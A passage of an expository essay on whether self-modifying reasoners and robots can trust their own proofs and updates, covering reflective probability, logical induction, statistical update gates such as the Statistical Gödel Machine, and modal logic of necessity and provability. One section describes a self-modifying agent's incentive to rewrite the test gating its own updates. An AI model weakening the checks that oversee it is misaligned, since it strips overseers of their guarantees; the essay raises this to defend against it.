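In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz found a way round this paradox. Write Pr(φ) for the probability that a reasoner assigns to a sentence φ. The reasoner's language also has a symbol for this function, so some of its sentences are about its own probabilities. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), in which Yudkowsky announced the result, gives two rules for all numbers a and b:

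- If a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.
- If Pr("a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b") > 0, then a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b.

Under the first rule, the reasoner is certain of any true statement that Pr(φ) lies strictly between two limits. The second rule follows from the first. If Pr(φ) were above b, for example, the reasoner would be certain that it was, and would therefore assign probability zero to "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b".

Let W be the sentence "You assign this sentence a probability below 30 per cent." W is equivalent to "Pr(W) < 0.3", so the reasoner must give both the same probability.

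1. Suppose Pr(W) = 0.29. The reasoner is then certain that Pr(W) lies between 0.28 and 0.295, and so below 0.3. But that is what W claims, so Pr(W) = 1, a contradiction.
2. Suppose Pr(W) = 0.31. The reasoner is then certain that Pr(W) is above 0.3, so Pr(W) = 0, again a contradiction.
3. The same reasoning excludes every other value except 0.3.
4. If Pr(W) = 0.3, the reasoner is certain that Pr(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or in any narrower interval around 0.3. The rules don't make it certain that the value is exactly 0.3. It can give probability 0.3 to "Pr(W) is a tiny bit below 0.3" and 0.7 to the alternative, which makes Pr(W) equal 0.3, as required.

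W says that Pr(W) < 0.3. If the reasoner knew its own probabilities exactly, it would be certain that Pr(W) = 0.3 and hence that W is false, so Pr(W) would have to be 0 instead. A very small imprecision avoids this contradiction. The reasoner is still slightly wrong about itself, because it assigns a probability of 0.3 to W, which is false. In the online discussion, one of the authors called the mismatch between < and ≤ in the two rules unsatisfying but accepted it as a modest limitation, adding that he never relied on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when writing code either.

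The authors used a fixed-point theorem to show that such a reasoner is possible. For each assignment of probabilities, they considered the assignments that would describe it correctly, and proved that at least one assignment describes itself correctly. The proof doesn't show how to compute such an assignment. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would remain unresolved until someone had a computable version and had worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it.

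The rules may also allow bad decisions, as in this example adapted from one by a participant in the discussion. Let G be the sentence "Pr(G) < 0.1", which must have probability 0.1. The robot can make 10 deliveries by a shortcut if G is false and none if G is true, or 5 by its usual route in either case. Since G has probability 0.1, the shortcut should allow 9 deliveries on average. But the rules appear to permit a robot that is certain it will take the usual route and also thinks that G would probably be true if it took the shortcut. This robot takes the usual route, as it predicted, and never finds out that the shortcut was better.

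### A market in theorems

Three years later, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at MIRI found an algorithm for a related kind of self-knowledge. Their paper *Logical Induction* (2016) treats probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays a dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents on day n means that Prₙ(φ) = 0.7.

Each day a "deductive process" publishes some theorems. For example, the set for day n, Dₙ, might contain every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. A trader looks at the prices and places orders. A trader is efficient if it can compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n.

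A "world" labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not", and it is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true. Write Vₙ(w) for what the trader's shares and cash would be worth on day n if world w were the real one. The trader exploits the market if the set

{Vₙ(w) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and w is plausible on day n}

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader risks a limited amount and can make unlimited gains. The logical induction criterion is then:

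**No efficiently computable trader exploits the market.**

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the proof appears on day 100. A trader who buys one share a day has paid 50 dollars by then for shares worth 100. She gains another 50 cents every day afterwards, so the market fails the criterion.

Sentences like W can also keep the market from settling on a price. Let χ be "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents." If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and everyone should buy; otherwise it is false and everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the price. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there. As with W, a small imprecision about one's own probabilities prevents the paradox.

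With this restriction, their algorithm satisfies the criterion for any theory whose axioms a computer can list. They call any market that satisfies the criterion a logical inductor, and they derive its other properties from the criterion alone.

One of these properties concerns facts that are easy to state but slow to check. Let the nth sentence be "At step n, the robot's program commands at most two metres per second", and suppose every such sentence is true but takes longer to confirm as n grows. The price of the nth sentence on day n still approaches a dollar, even if the calculation won't finish until much later. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy shares when the price was too low, wait for the proof and collect a dollar for each.

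The same method shows that a logical inductor's beliefs about its own current probabilities become accurate, apart from small errors, and that it learns to trust its future probabilities. Roughly, supposing that it will later assign φ a probability above p, it already assigns φ a probability of at least p. This resembles the reflection principle □P → P, with "will later find probable" in place of "proves". An abstract for a talk at the University of Pennsylvania describes the inductor as assigning high probability to "its own predictions being accurate". The result concerns the same algorithm at a later time, so a robot would need a further argument to trust a successor that runs a different one.

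### No contradiction so far

A logical inductor for a consistent theory T learns to expect that no short proof in T ends in a contradiction, however generously we define "short". For example, let the nth sentence be "No proof of a contradiction in T has 2ⁿ or fewer symbols." Each sentence is provable, because a computer can check all the proofs up to that length. Since the sentences are also quick to write down, the probability that the inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

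The consistency statement Con(T) covers proofs of every length. A logical inductor's probability for a sentence approaches 1 only if T proves the sentence. By Gödel's second theorem, T doesn't prove Con(T), so the probability of Con(T) approaches a limit below 1. If T doesn't prove ¬Con(T) either, the limit is also above 0.

The probability of Con(T) can't reach 1, because a trader could then exploit the market by betting on ¬Con(T). Suppose she starts with one dollar. She spends 50 cents on a share when its price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on. T never refutes ¬Con(T), so there is always a plausible world in which each of her shares is worth a dollar. If the price fell towards zero, she could buy any number of shares without risking more than her dollar, so her possible winnings would have no limit. This counts as exploiting the market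 even though no share would ever pay out.

An extreme case is the theory U from earlier, which is consistent but proves that it isn't. A logical inductor for U becomes nearly certain that no proof of a contradiction exists up to a given length, even as that length grows, while its probability for Con(U) falls to zero. These beliefs are compatible because the plausible worlds include non-standard ones, in which a "proof" of a contradiction has a length greater than any ordinary number.

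An engineer therefore shouldn't use the probability that a logical inductor assigns to Con(T) to estimate the chance that somebody will find a contradiction. If she is confident that T is consistent, she can condition the inductor's probabilities on Con(T). The result is a logical inductor for T with Con(T) as an extra axiom, but she has again supplied that axiom herself.

### Right in the end

After infinitely many days, a logical inductor's probabilities are perfectly coherent, but it is unclear how much this helps a robot that has to decide tonight. Garrabrant and colleagues note that on day 17 a logical inductor might assign 0.12 to "φ and ψ" but only 0.01 to ψ, which is impossible for coherent probabilities. A logical inductor also still satisfies the logical induction criterion if its probabilities are changed in any way on finitely many days, so for the first million days it might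 be certain that deleting the speed limit is safe.

The criterion also allows any finite number of errors, because a trader exploits the market only by making unlimited profits. That may be reasonable for arithmetic, where a reasoner can correct a mistake later, but a robot that injures someone can't undo the injury. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing time, has poor bounds on how soon its beliefs improve, and doesn't select which questions to spend computation on.

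It does show that a computable reasoner can trust itself to a useful degree without paradox, a possibility the 2013 proof left open. It also suggests a way to criticise finite reasoners. If the engineer finds a simple betting strategy that keeps making money at odds set by the robot's probabilities, she has found a pattern the robot should have learned.

### Estimates that a new argument can overturn

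*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a different replacement for proof, called a heuristic estimator. This is an efficient program that takes a statement and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the statement's probability. A proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a proof, but a heuristic estimator always gives an answer and may revise it when someone supplies another argument.

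Its main tool is to treat two things as unrelated until there is a reason not to. Suppose the robot's brake and speed cap each fail on one trip in a thousand. Without further information, the estimator would multiply these rates and predict that both fail on one trip in a million. If someone then points out that both run off the same battery, the estimate should rise sharply.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that such an estimator might trust itself where a proof system cannot. The idea has some appeal because Löb's argument depends on conclusions that stand once derived, whereas an estimator can stop trusting an earlier estimate. But the proposal is more a research problem than a result. Christiano and colleagues list six properties a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and they knew of no estimator with all six.

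The estimates can also be badly wrong while appearing certain. The same method would assign probability 1 to the claim that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring whole numbers are both prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbours is even. Christiano and colleagues explain that the probability accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection, which is often a safety engineer's main worry.

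### A budget for bad updates

An engineer can also test each new version of the robot without requiring the robot to trust anything. But each test carries some risk of error, and over many nights these risks add up. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Statistical Gödel Machine, which deals with this by making each test stricter than the last.

It replaces the original Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test that compares the current version with a proposed one. The designers choose a total error budget, say 5 per cent, for the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. The kth test may use

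5% ÷ [k × (k + 1)]

of the budget, which means that it accepts a change that is no improvement with at most that probability.

| Test | Allowed chance of error | Total spent so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.833% | 3.333% |
| 3 | 0.417% | 3.75% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.545% |
| 40 | 0.003% | 4.878% |

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first k shares add up to 5% × k/(k + 1), which is always less than 5 per cent. The chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the machine can run tests forever and still have at most a 5 per cent chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help. A test uses up its share even if it ends in rejection.

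Later tests need stronger evidence, so the machine misses more real improvements. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, with at most 512 observations per test, a modest improvement passed an ordinary 5 per cent test 28.7 per cent of the time. By the tenth test under the budget, it passed only 4.6 per cent of the time, and no test at that stage with the same number of observations could have raised that above 14.6 per cent.

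Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence from each test has a fixed maximum strength, the machine will accept only finitely many changes. Under those conditions, it can't meet the earlier requirement that a gate's rates of accepting good changes add up to infinity. The proof gives no useful estimate of when the improvements stop, because its bound on the number of accepted changes involves 2⁵¹² for 512 observations.

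In one experiment, the Statistical Gödel Machine adjusted a program for calculating integrals. A quick screening test alone accepted at least one bad change in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs, while the machine accepted none but needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons. A simpler rule, which allowed every confirming test the full 5 per cent risk of error, also accepted no bad changes. It needed fewer comparisons than the machine and produced a slightly better program.

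The budget made a clearer difference in simulations with 40 proposed changes per run. Under the simpler rule, 3.35 to 3.95 per cent of runs had at least one false acceptance, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 per cent under the budget. But nearly all the false acceptances that the budget prevented were of changes with no effect. Even the simpler rule accepted a harmful change in at most one run out of 2,000, and it produced better final results than the budget in all four settings.

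Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. They trained three copies of it further with different learning rates (which control how much each training step alters the network), chose the best, and compared it with the original on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The new version alone was right on 3,941 images and the original alone on 954, so the machine accepted the change. A second round of training produced a version that alone was right on 401 images, while its parent alone was right on 405. The machine rejects a change when the evidence of improvement is too weak, so it rejected this version, although on a separate set of images it was 0.04 percentage points better than its parent.

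### Benchmarks and the room to overfit

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, accepts weaker evidence. It rewrites the code of coding agents and scores the results on programming benchmarks, without requiring proof or setting a lifetime error budget. It keeps an archive of versions to build on, so a lucky score does less damage than it would in a machine that overwrites itself. Luck is still a problem for any search guided by scores. If 100 useless edits each have an independent 5 per cent chance of looking like an improvement, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent.

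*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when a self-modifying learner can still learn from limited data. The answer depends on capacity, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can match whatever the labels are. Suppose the robot predicts from one sensor reading whether the floor is slippery, using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 99 can match the labels on any 100 different readings, even if "slippery" and "dry" were assigned by coin toss. A perfect match on those readings is therefore no evidence that the polynomial will get the next one right.

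An agent might raise the degree by one whenever that improves its fit, but without a limit it can eventually fit any data. Wang and colleagues prove that learning with guarantees for every possible source of data remains possible if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the predictors the agent could reach, taken together. Their agent changes itself only after formally proving that the change raises its immediate utility. These proofs can all be correct while the agent loses its ability to learn, because they are about its score on data it has already seen.

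They propose accepting a change only if the new predictors belong to a family of limited capacity, chosen in advance, and the error on separate validation data falls by more than a set margin plus what sampling luck could explain. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least the margin. If the robot starts with 30 per cent errors, the best predictor in the family makes 10 per cent, and the margin is one percentage point, the robot can accept at most 20 changes.

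The two-condition rule can reuse the same validation data for many changes because its allowance for luck covers the whole family at once, but the engineer must fix the family and the thresholds before looking at that data. The Statistical Gödel Machine instead draws a new sample and uses part of its budget for each test.

### How a statistical certificate can fail

All these guarantees assume that the test data resemble what the system will meet in use. A robot that passes every test in summer may still skid in winter. The image classifier's certificate is even narrower, since it covers accuracy on one pool of 49,968 images. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated feedback from such a pool can raise a classifier's score on it without making the classifier better at other images.

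The tests must also measure what the engineer cares about. An update that adds a few deliveries on most days but runs someone over once a year might raise the average score, and the Statistical Gödel Machine doesn't limit rare, catastrophic losses. A gate can also correctly approve a series of updates that each raise the measured score while true performance declines, as happened with the deadlines above.

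People can misapply a valid test. The first version of Wu and colleagues' paper reported a certified gain of 5.5 percentage points on a standard set of images. The revised version reports 1.5 points for properly matched comparisons and explains that the larger figure used a different baseline. It also no longer counts two other reported successes as certified, because their lower bounds were below zero, so the changes might have made things worse.

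A self-modifying system might also alter the test. If the robot can rewrite the program that draws the samples, sets the thresholds or tracks the budget, the guarantee no longer applies. Wang and colleagues note that an agent may have an incentive to weaken such a gate, since it blocks changes that would raise the agent's utility. They recommend keeping the gate fixed, enforcing it from outside, or requiring any change to it to preserve the limit on capacity. The last option needs another gate to check that requirement, and they do not claim to have solved the resulting regress.

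## Whether a proof of safety is necessary or contingent

Much of the appeal of proving a robot safe, instead of testing it, is that a theorem stays true when conditions change, whereas a robot that passed its tests in summer may fail in winter. Enthusiasts who call a proved system safe "with mathematical necessity" are conflating several facts, only some of which could not have been otherwise.

### Four questions about one proof

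Suppose the robot's program prints a derivation in PA whose last line is "Program p never commands more than two metres per second", where p is the long number that codes the program. An engineer who wants to rely on it can ask:

- Is the last line a necessary truth?
- Is the derivation valid, meaning that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule?
- Did a machine in fact produce this derivation, and did someone check it correctly?
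- Does the result apply to the robot in front of her?

The last line is about numbers. Program p is a fixed list of instructions, and calculation determines its output for any given sensor records. So if the line is true, it could not have been false. A technician could have installed different instructions, but that would have been a different program with a different code number. By contrast, "The robot in bay 3 never moves faster than two metres per second" is contingent even if it is true, because somebody might push the robot down a ramp.

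Whether a derivation is valid is also a necessary matter, because a derivation is a finite list of formulas and the rules determine whether each one is allowed. But its validity doesn't determine whether its conclusion is true. Kempe's 1879 argument that four colours suffice for any map was invalid, though its conclusion is true. In the theory that adds "PA is inconsistent" to PA, that sentence has a valid one-line proof. If PA is consistent, this necessarily valid proof has a necessarily false conclusion.

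Producing and checking a proof are contingent events. The power might have failed halfway through the search, or the engineer might have read the report on some other program. Whether the result applies to this robot is also contingent, since it depends on bugs, hardware and specifications. The necessary facts are therefore about numbers and lists of formulas, and calling the robot itself necessarily safe mistakenly applies their necessity to a machine.

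### Provable and necessary

The consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA) shows that a truth can be necessary without being provable in a given theory. If PA is consistent, then Con(PA), the sentence stating that PA is consistent, is true but not provable in PA. Philosophers usually hold that Con(PA) is then also necessary. Roughly, they argue that if somebody had found a contradiction in PA in a different possible history, the proof would have been a finite list of formulas. The same list would pass the same check in our own history, so PA would be inconsistent here too. Therefore, if no such list exists, none could have existed. The argument assumes that finite lists and the results of checking them do not vary between possible situations, which a few philosophers dispute.

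*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) gives an example of a theory that nobody knows to be consistent or inconsistent. The theory, PA + R, is PA with the Riemann hypothesis (R) as an extra axiom. R is an unproved conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, and the logician Georg Kreisel showed that it can be stated as "a certain calculation never finds a counterexample". If R is false, PA can refute it by calculation, so PA + R is inconsistent. If R is true, PA + R has only true axioms and is consistent. "PA + R is consistent" is therefore either necessarily true or necessarily false, but mathematicians cannot yet tell which.

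Con(PA) is false in some non-standard structures that satisfy PA's axioms, but this doesn't show that Con(PA) could have been false. The "proof" of a contradiction in such a structure is an extra element, not a natural number, so the structure shows only that PA's axioms can be true of things other than the natural numbers. Similarly, the sentence 0′ = 0 is true in a structure whose only object is its own successor, but this doesn't mean that one could have been zero.

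Logicians can still treat such structures as possible worlds, as *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm* (2018) does. It counts a statement as necessary in a structure if the statement holds in every structure that extends it. If the axioms are PA's, "PA is inconsistent" is then possible in the ordinary numbers, because some of their extensions contain a "proof" of a contradiction. But the paper also shows that an arithmetical statement is necessary in this sense only when the structure contains a proof of it from a limited part of the axioms, so for the ordinary numbers this kind of necessity is just provability.

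A sentence can also be provable and contingent. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has an axiom about how its instruction pointer moves, and an axiom has a one-line proof. Assuming that the machine's axioms are true, all four combinations occur:

| | The machine's theory T proves it | T does not prove it |
|---|---|---|
| **Necessary** | 2430 = 2 × 3⁵ × 5 | Con(T) |
| **Contingent** | The instruction pointer goes up by one unless a jump occurs | A parcel is blocking the fire exit |

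### One symbol, two logics

Logicians write □ both for "it is provable that" and for "it is necessary that", which makes the two easy to confuse. For necessity, the principle □P → P is about as basic as principles get, since whatever could not have been false is not false. The standard logic of provability, called GL, has Löb's theorem in its place:

□(□P → P) → □P.

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL contains exactly the general principles about provability in PA that PA itself can prove. Adding □P → P to GL would ruin it:

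1. □P → P, the added principle.
2. □(□P → P), because the logic allows □ in front of anything it proves.
3. □P, from line 2 and Löb's principle.
4. P, from lines 1 and 3.

Since P could be any sentence, the enlarged logic would prove everything.

If PA is sound, every instance of □P → P is still true. Solovay also described the logic of all true general principles about PA's provability, including those PA cannot prove. This logic includes □P → P but lacks the rule used in line 2. So provability in a sound theory guarantees truth, just as necessity does, but the theory cannot prove this in general about itself.

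In 1963 Richard Montague showed what follows if necessity behaves like provability in one respect but not in the other. Provability is a predicate that applies to the code numbers of sentences. Suppose "is necessary" is such a predicate too, and that a theory T with enough arithmetic has two rules: whatever is necessary is true, and whatever T proves is necessary. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence M that T proves equivalent to "M is not necessary".

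This leads to the same paradox as the agent that considers the sentence "I do not know this". T proves that M is not necessary. That statement is equivalent to M, so T also proves M, which makes M necessary. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001) notes that Montague's result covers idealised knowledge as well as necessity, and that Richmond Thomason found a similar result for idealised belief in 1980.

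Logicians usually avoid the contradiction by treating "necessarily" as an operator, which, like "not", makes a longer sentence when placed in front of a sentence. The diagonal lemma concerns formulas about numbers, so it doesn't produce a sentence that denies its own necessity in this sense. Montague, quoted in Grim (1993), thought that anyone who insisted on treating necessity as a predicate would have to give up "virtually all of modal logic". Grim doubts that the choice between predicate and operator is what matters. He describes systems in which formulas can encode other formulas, and the paradox returns in those systems even for operators.

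The theorem is relevant to a robot because the robot stores sentences as strings of symbols. If its designers gave it a formula that picks out the necessary sentences, along with both of Montague's rules, its theory would be inconsistent and could prove that any change to its code is safe. They can instead give it a provability predicate without □P → P, or a necessity operator with that principle. The operator won't give the robot the general trust in its own proofs that the engineer originally asked for, because the robot still can't infer "necessarily P" from "T proves P".

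### Where the "necessarily" goes

From here on, □ means "necessarily". Let A be the claim that the robot's memory holds program p and its hardware behaves as the axioms describe. Let S be the claim that the robot never issues a command above two metres per second. These two statements sound alike in English:

- □(A → S): necessarily, if A holds, then the robot is safe.
- A → □S: if A holds, then the robot is necessarily safe.

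A safety proof can establish □(A → S). It does not support A → □S, which is false if A is true and the robot might have been unsafe. If a technician had installed a reckless program last week, both A and S would be false. That possibility is consistent with "if A, then S", but it is enough to make S contingent. From □(A → S) and A, the engineer may conclude S. To conclude □S she would need □A, which is false because the technician could have installed the reckless program.

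Medieval logicians distinguished the necessity of an inference from the necessity of its conclusion. People still confuse the two, partly because of the word "must". In "If the hardware obeys the axioms, the robot must be safe", "must" signals that one claim follows from another, but because it comes right before "be safe", it seems to describe the robot.

Formal proofs can encourage the mistake by leaving A out of the theorem. For example, the target theorem of a Gödel machine has no "if" in it, because the assumptions about hardware are among the machine's axioms. But a theory with A as an extra axiom proves S exactly when the theory without it proves A → S. So the engineer should read the theorem as a conditional guarantee, even when it states no condition.

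### The theory a machine happens to use

If the robot now reasons in PA, then "PA is consistent" and "The theory this robot uses is consistent" have the same truth value. But the second is contingent even if it is true, because the designers could have added 0 = 0′ to the robot's axioms by mistake, and a careless rewrite could still add it.

The difference comes from how the two sentences pick out a theory. "PA" names a fixed set of axioms, and we mean those axioms even when we discuss situations in which nobody uses them. "The theory this robot uses" is a description, which fits different theories in different situations. The philosopher Saul Kripke called expressions of the fixed kind rigid designators. A sentence that combines a description with "could not" then has two readings:

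- The robot uses a certain theory, PA, and PA could not have been inconsistent.
- The robot could not have used an inconsistent theory.

The first is true if PA is consistent, and the second is false.

The same ambiguity affects safety certificates. A certificate for program p, identified by its code, remains correct forever, but after an update the robot in bay 3 may no longer run p. A certificate for "whatever program is running in bay 3" would still apply after the update, but nobody could prove it from arithmetic alone, because arithmetic doesn't determine what technicians install. The engineer can have a necessary truth about p or a contingent claim about the robot, but either way she has to check which program the robot runs.

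What a theory can prove also depends on the wording of a description, as Feferman's "harmless axioms of PA" showed.

### Knowing that one is a machine, and knowing which

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf used this point about naming against Lucas's claim that minds surpass machines. In Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a reprint of his 1967 paper, the argument concerns a person who can prove only truths. Slightly simplified, it goes as follows:

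1. Everything the mathematician can prove is true, so it is consistent, along with everything that follows from it by logic. She has now proved this much about herself.
2. Suppose that a machine W outputs everything that follows from what she can prove.
3. Suppose that she has W's program, and can prove that W's output includes basic arithmetic and contains nothing beyond what follows from what she can prove.
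4. She can then prove that W is consistent. Since she has its program, she can write this as the arithmetical sentence Con(W).
5. By line 2, W outputs Con(W). By Gödel's second theorem W is inconsistent, which contradicts line 4.

Lucas would reject line 2 and conclude that no machine can match the mathematician. Benacerraf pointed out that line 3 might be false instead. She may be a machine whose program is too complicated for her to work out which machine she is. Showing her the program wouldn't help, even if she didn't recognise it as her own, because she still couldn't prove what line 3 requires. Line 3 also requires her to have the program in readable form. If W were a sealed box that printed theorems, she might be sure that the box was consistent and still not know which sentence was Con(W).

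In *Satan stultified*, Lucas (1968) replied that he had never offered a direct proof that the mind is more than a machine, only a method for refuting any machine that an opponent put forward. The method does not refute an opponent who claims that some machine matches the mind but declines to name one.

William Reinhardt worked out whether this opponent's position is consistent. He wrote K for what an idealised mathematician knows and assumed that she

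- knows every truth of logic and the axioms of PA,
- knows whatever follows from what she knows,
- knows only truths,
- knows that she knows whatever she knows, and
- knows all of this about herself.

Koellner uses these assumptions, along with some standard ones about truth, because they are as favorable to Lucas's argument as he could want. There are three claims to test, in which Fₑ stands for the output of machine number e.

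| Claim about her knowledge of arithmetic | In symbols | Consistent with the assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine's output matches it | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Yes, as Reinhardt proved |
| She knows that some machine's output matches it | K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Yes, as Timothy Carlson proved |
| Some particular machine is such that she knows its output matches it | ∃e K (K = Fₑ) | No, as Reinhardt proved |

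The last two claims differ only in the order of K and ∃e. A ticket seller may know that somebody in town has won the lottery without knowing who won. The third claim fails because the mathematician knows that her knowledge is true. If she also knew that her knowledge matched the output of machine 119, she would know that machine 119 was consistent. Machine 119 would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

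A review of Carlson's *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000) expresses the second claim as "I know I am a Turing machine". Koellner suspects that people who thought they had refuted mechanism had noticed only that the third claim fails. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a more basic objection to the Lucas argument. The argument assumes that we can reason coherently about our own mathematical attitudes, but the paradox of "I do not know this" gives reason to doubt that we can. Reinhardt's assumptions avoid the paradox by treating K as an operator.

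Unlike Reinhardt's mathematician, a robot has its own code stored in its memory. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) shows what such a machine must give up. For each number n, Alexander defines a set of axioms that includes PA, most of Reinhardt's assumptions, and the claim that the machine knows a sentence exactly when program n lists it. Kleene's theorem about programs with access to their own code guarantees that, for some n, program n lists exactly what follows from the nth set of axioms. For that n, the claim about program n is true.

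The resulting machine knows its own code, and everything it knows is true, but it doesn't know that everything it knows is true. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) makes the same tradeoff by restricting where a rule applies, so that the machine is truthful without knowing it. Solovay's logic of true principles has a similar restriction. An idealised machine can therefore know that it is truthful and that it has some code, as Carlson's result shows, or it can know exactly which code it has. It can't know both, although an engineer studying it from outside can.

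Alexander reports a related result: if a group of machines is ordered so that no chain goes down forever, each machine can know the exact code of every machine in the group and the truthfulness of all those below it. If some chain does go down forever, no such group exists, provided the machines also know some elementary facts about ordinals. A robot that replaces itself every night and wants to know that each successor is truthful therefore faces the same countdown that limits agents approving their successors by proof.

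These theorems are about knowledge with the certainty of proof, in an agent that knows every consequence of what it knows. Shapiro (2006) notes in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* that a person who can't prove she is a particular machine might still have very good inductive evidence that she is. Similarly, a robot can have good evidence, short of proof, that its conclusions tend to be true.

### Necessary truths learned by observation

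Kripke argued in lectures in 1970 that we can know some necessary truths only by observation, which most philosophers until then had assumed was impossible. For example, chemists had to discover that water is H₂O. But water could not have lacked hydrogen, because a liquid without hydrogen would not have been water, even if it looked and tasted like water.

Programs provide similar examples. Suppose the engineer connects a cable to the robot in bay 3, names the program she finds there Alpha, and reads its code. One step reduces any speed command above two metres per second to two. If a program could not have had different code, Alpha could not have lacked this step, so "Alpha caps its speed commands" is necessarily true, even though she had to inspect the robot to learn this.

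The necessary truth is about Alpha, and it is contingent that the robot in bay 3 runs Alpha, so an inspection does not show that the robot is necessarily safe. Whether the truth about Alpha is necessary also depends on what counts as the same program. Programmers often call a program the same one after an update, and in that looser sense Alpha might well have lacked the cap.

Kripke also argued that some contingent truths can be known without observation. His example was the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre. Whoever defines the metre as that bar's length knows without measuring that the bar is a metre long, although it could have been longer. The engineer could likewise define one "zip" as the robot's actual top speed. She would then know without testing the robot that its top speed was one zip, but not whether a zip was more than two metres per second.

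### Could "I am safe" be true whenever a machine prints it?

In the 1970s the philosopher David Kaplan drew attention to the sentence "I am here now". It is true whenever somebody says it, because the speaker is always at the place and time of speaking, but it is also contingent. When the engineer says it in the depot at noon, she reports that she is in the depot at noon, and she could have stayed at home. The rules for "I", "here" and "now" guarantee that she speaks truly, but they don't make the fact she reports necessary.

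A system that could certify its own safety in this way would escape Gödel's and Löb's theorems, because those theorems are about proofs. Some sentences are true whenever a program prints them, such as "This program has produced some output", because printing them makes them true. But a robot can print "I am safe" while driving at three metres per second, so printing that sentence doesn't make it true.

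The designers could connect the sentence to the fact. For example, they could build a sign reading "Speed limited" that gets power only through the circuit that limits the speed, so that it lights up only when the limit is working. Such devices are useful, but the connection depends on the wiring rather than on what the words mean. A wiring fault could break it, so somebody has to inspect the wiring.

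Defining a "safe" robot as one that can print the sentence "I am safe" would also connect printing the sentence to being safe. Every robot that printed it would then be right, but nobody would learn anything about its driving. Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent in T to its own provability, is similar. Löb showed that T proves it, so in a sense the sentence does validate itself, but we learn from it only that it has a proof.

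Even "I am here now" can mislead when it is heard later, as when an answering machine plays it back after the speaker has left. Similarly, a screen may still display "I am running" an hour after the program has crashed.

### Quine and Field

The philosopher W. V. Quine did not accept that the word "necessary" is clear enough to use. In 1943 he pointed out that nine seems to be necessarily greater than seven, while the number of planets, then counted as nine, seems to be only contingently greater than seven. Because these are the same number, he concluded that necessity depends on how we describe a thing and does not belong to the thing itself. The usual answer is Kripke's distinction between fixed names and descriptions.

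Quine also thought that modal logic began in a confusion between using a sentence and mentioning it. Ruth Barcan Marcus, a founder of quantified modal logic, reports his charge that it was "conceived in sin". He held that "is necessary" should be a predicate that applies to a quoted sentence. Montague's theorem shows that we would then have to give up the usual rules for necessity, which is a problem for people who want modal logic, though Quine did not want it.

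More broadly, he doubted in 1951 that there is a sharp boundary between statements that are true whatever happens and statements that experience could lead us to abandon. He thought even a law of logic might be revised if this simplified physics enough. If he was right, the theorem about program p differs only in degree from the claim that the robot's memory holds p.

The engineer can work much as before. If a robot with a safety proof is seen speeding, she will suspect the wheels first, then the memory and the proof checker, and arithmetic last. Quine could explain that order by how much else she would have to change if she gave up each belief. She needs the theorem to be true, but it's hard to think of a decision that also requires it to be true in every possible situation.

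Hartry Field argued in 1980 that science can do without numbers and that we have no good reason to believe they exist. He later held that their existence is contingent, and that there are no numbers but there might have been. On this view, "There is a prime number between 10 and 12" is false when taken literally. "No number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA" is true, but only because there are no numbers, and "Every number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA" is true for the same reason. Field therefore expresses consistency instead as the logical possibility that the axioms are all true together.

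Bob Hale and Crispin Wright objected that nothing could explain why numbers happened not to exist, since their existence wouldn't depend on anything else. Field replied that some contingent facts may have no explanation. The two sides seem to have different ideas of what a contingent fact has to be, and it is not obvious how either could persuade the other.

A safety proof depends less on whether numbers exist than one might fear. Field argued that mathematics is a shortcut, because any conclusion about physical things that follows from physical premises and mathematics together also follows from the physical premises alone. The engineer's inference from the robot's circuits to its commands would then remain valid in a world without numbers. Incompleteness complicates this defence. Stewart Shapiro showed in 1983 that if a physical theory is rich enough to imitate arithmetic, adding mathematics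 can make it possible to derive physical statements that the theory alone cannot prove. Field could answer that the physical premises imply these statements even though no derivation from them exists, but an engineer who wants a proof to check needs the derivation.

### Proofs that nobody has read

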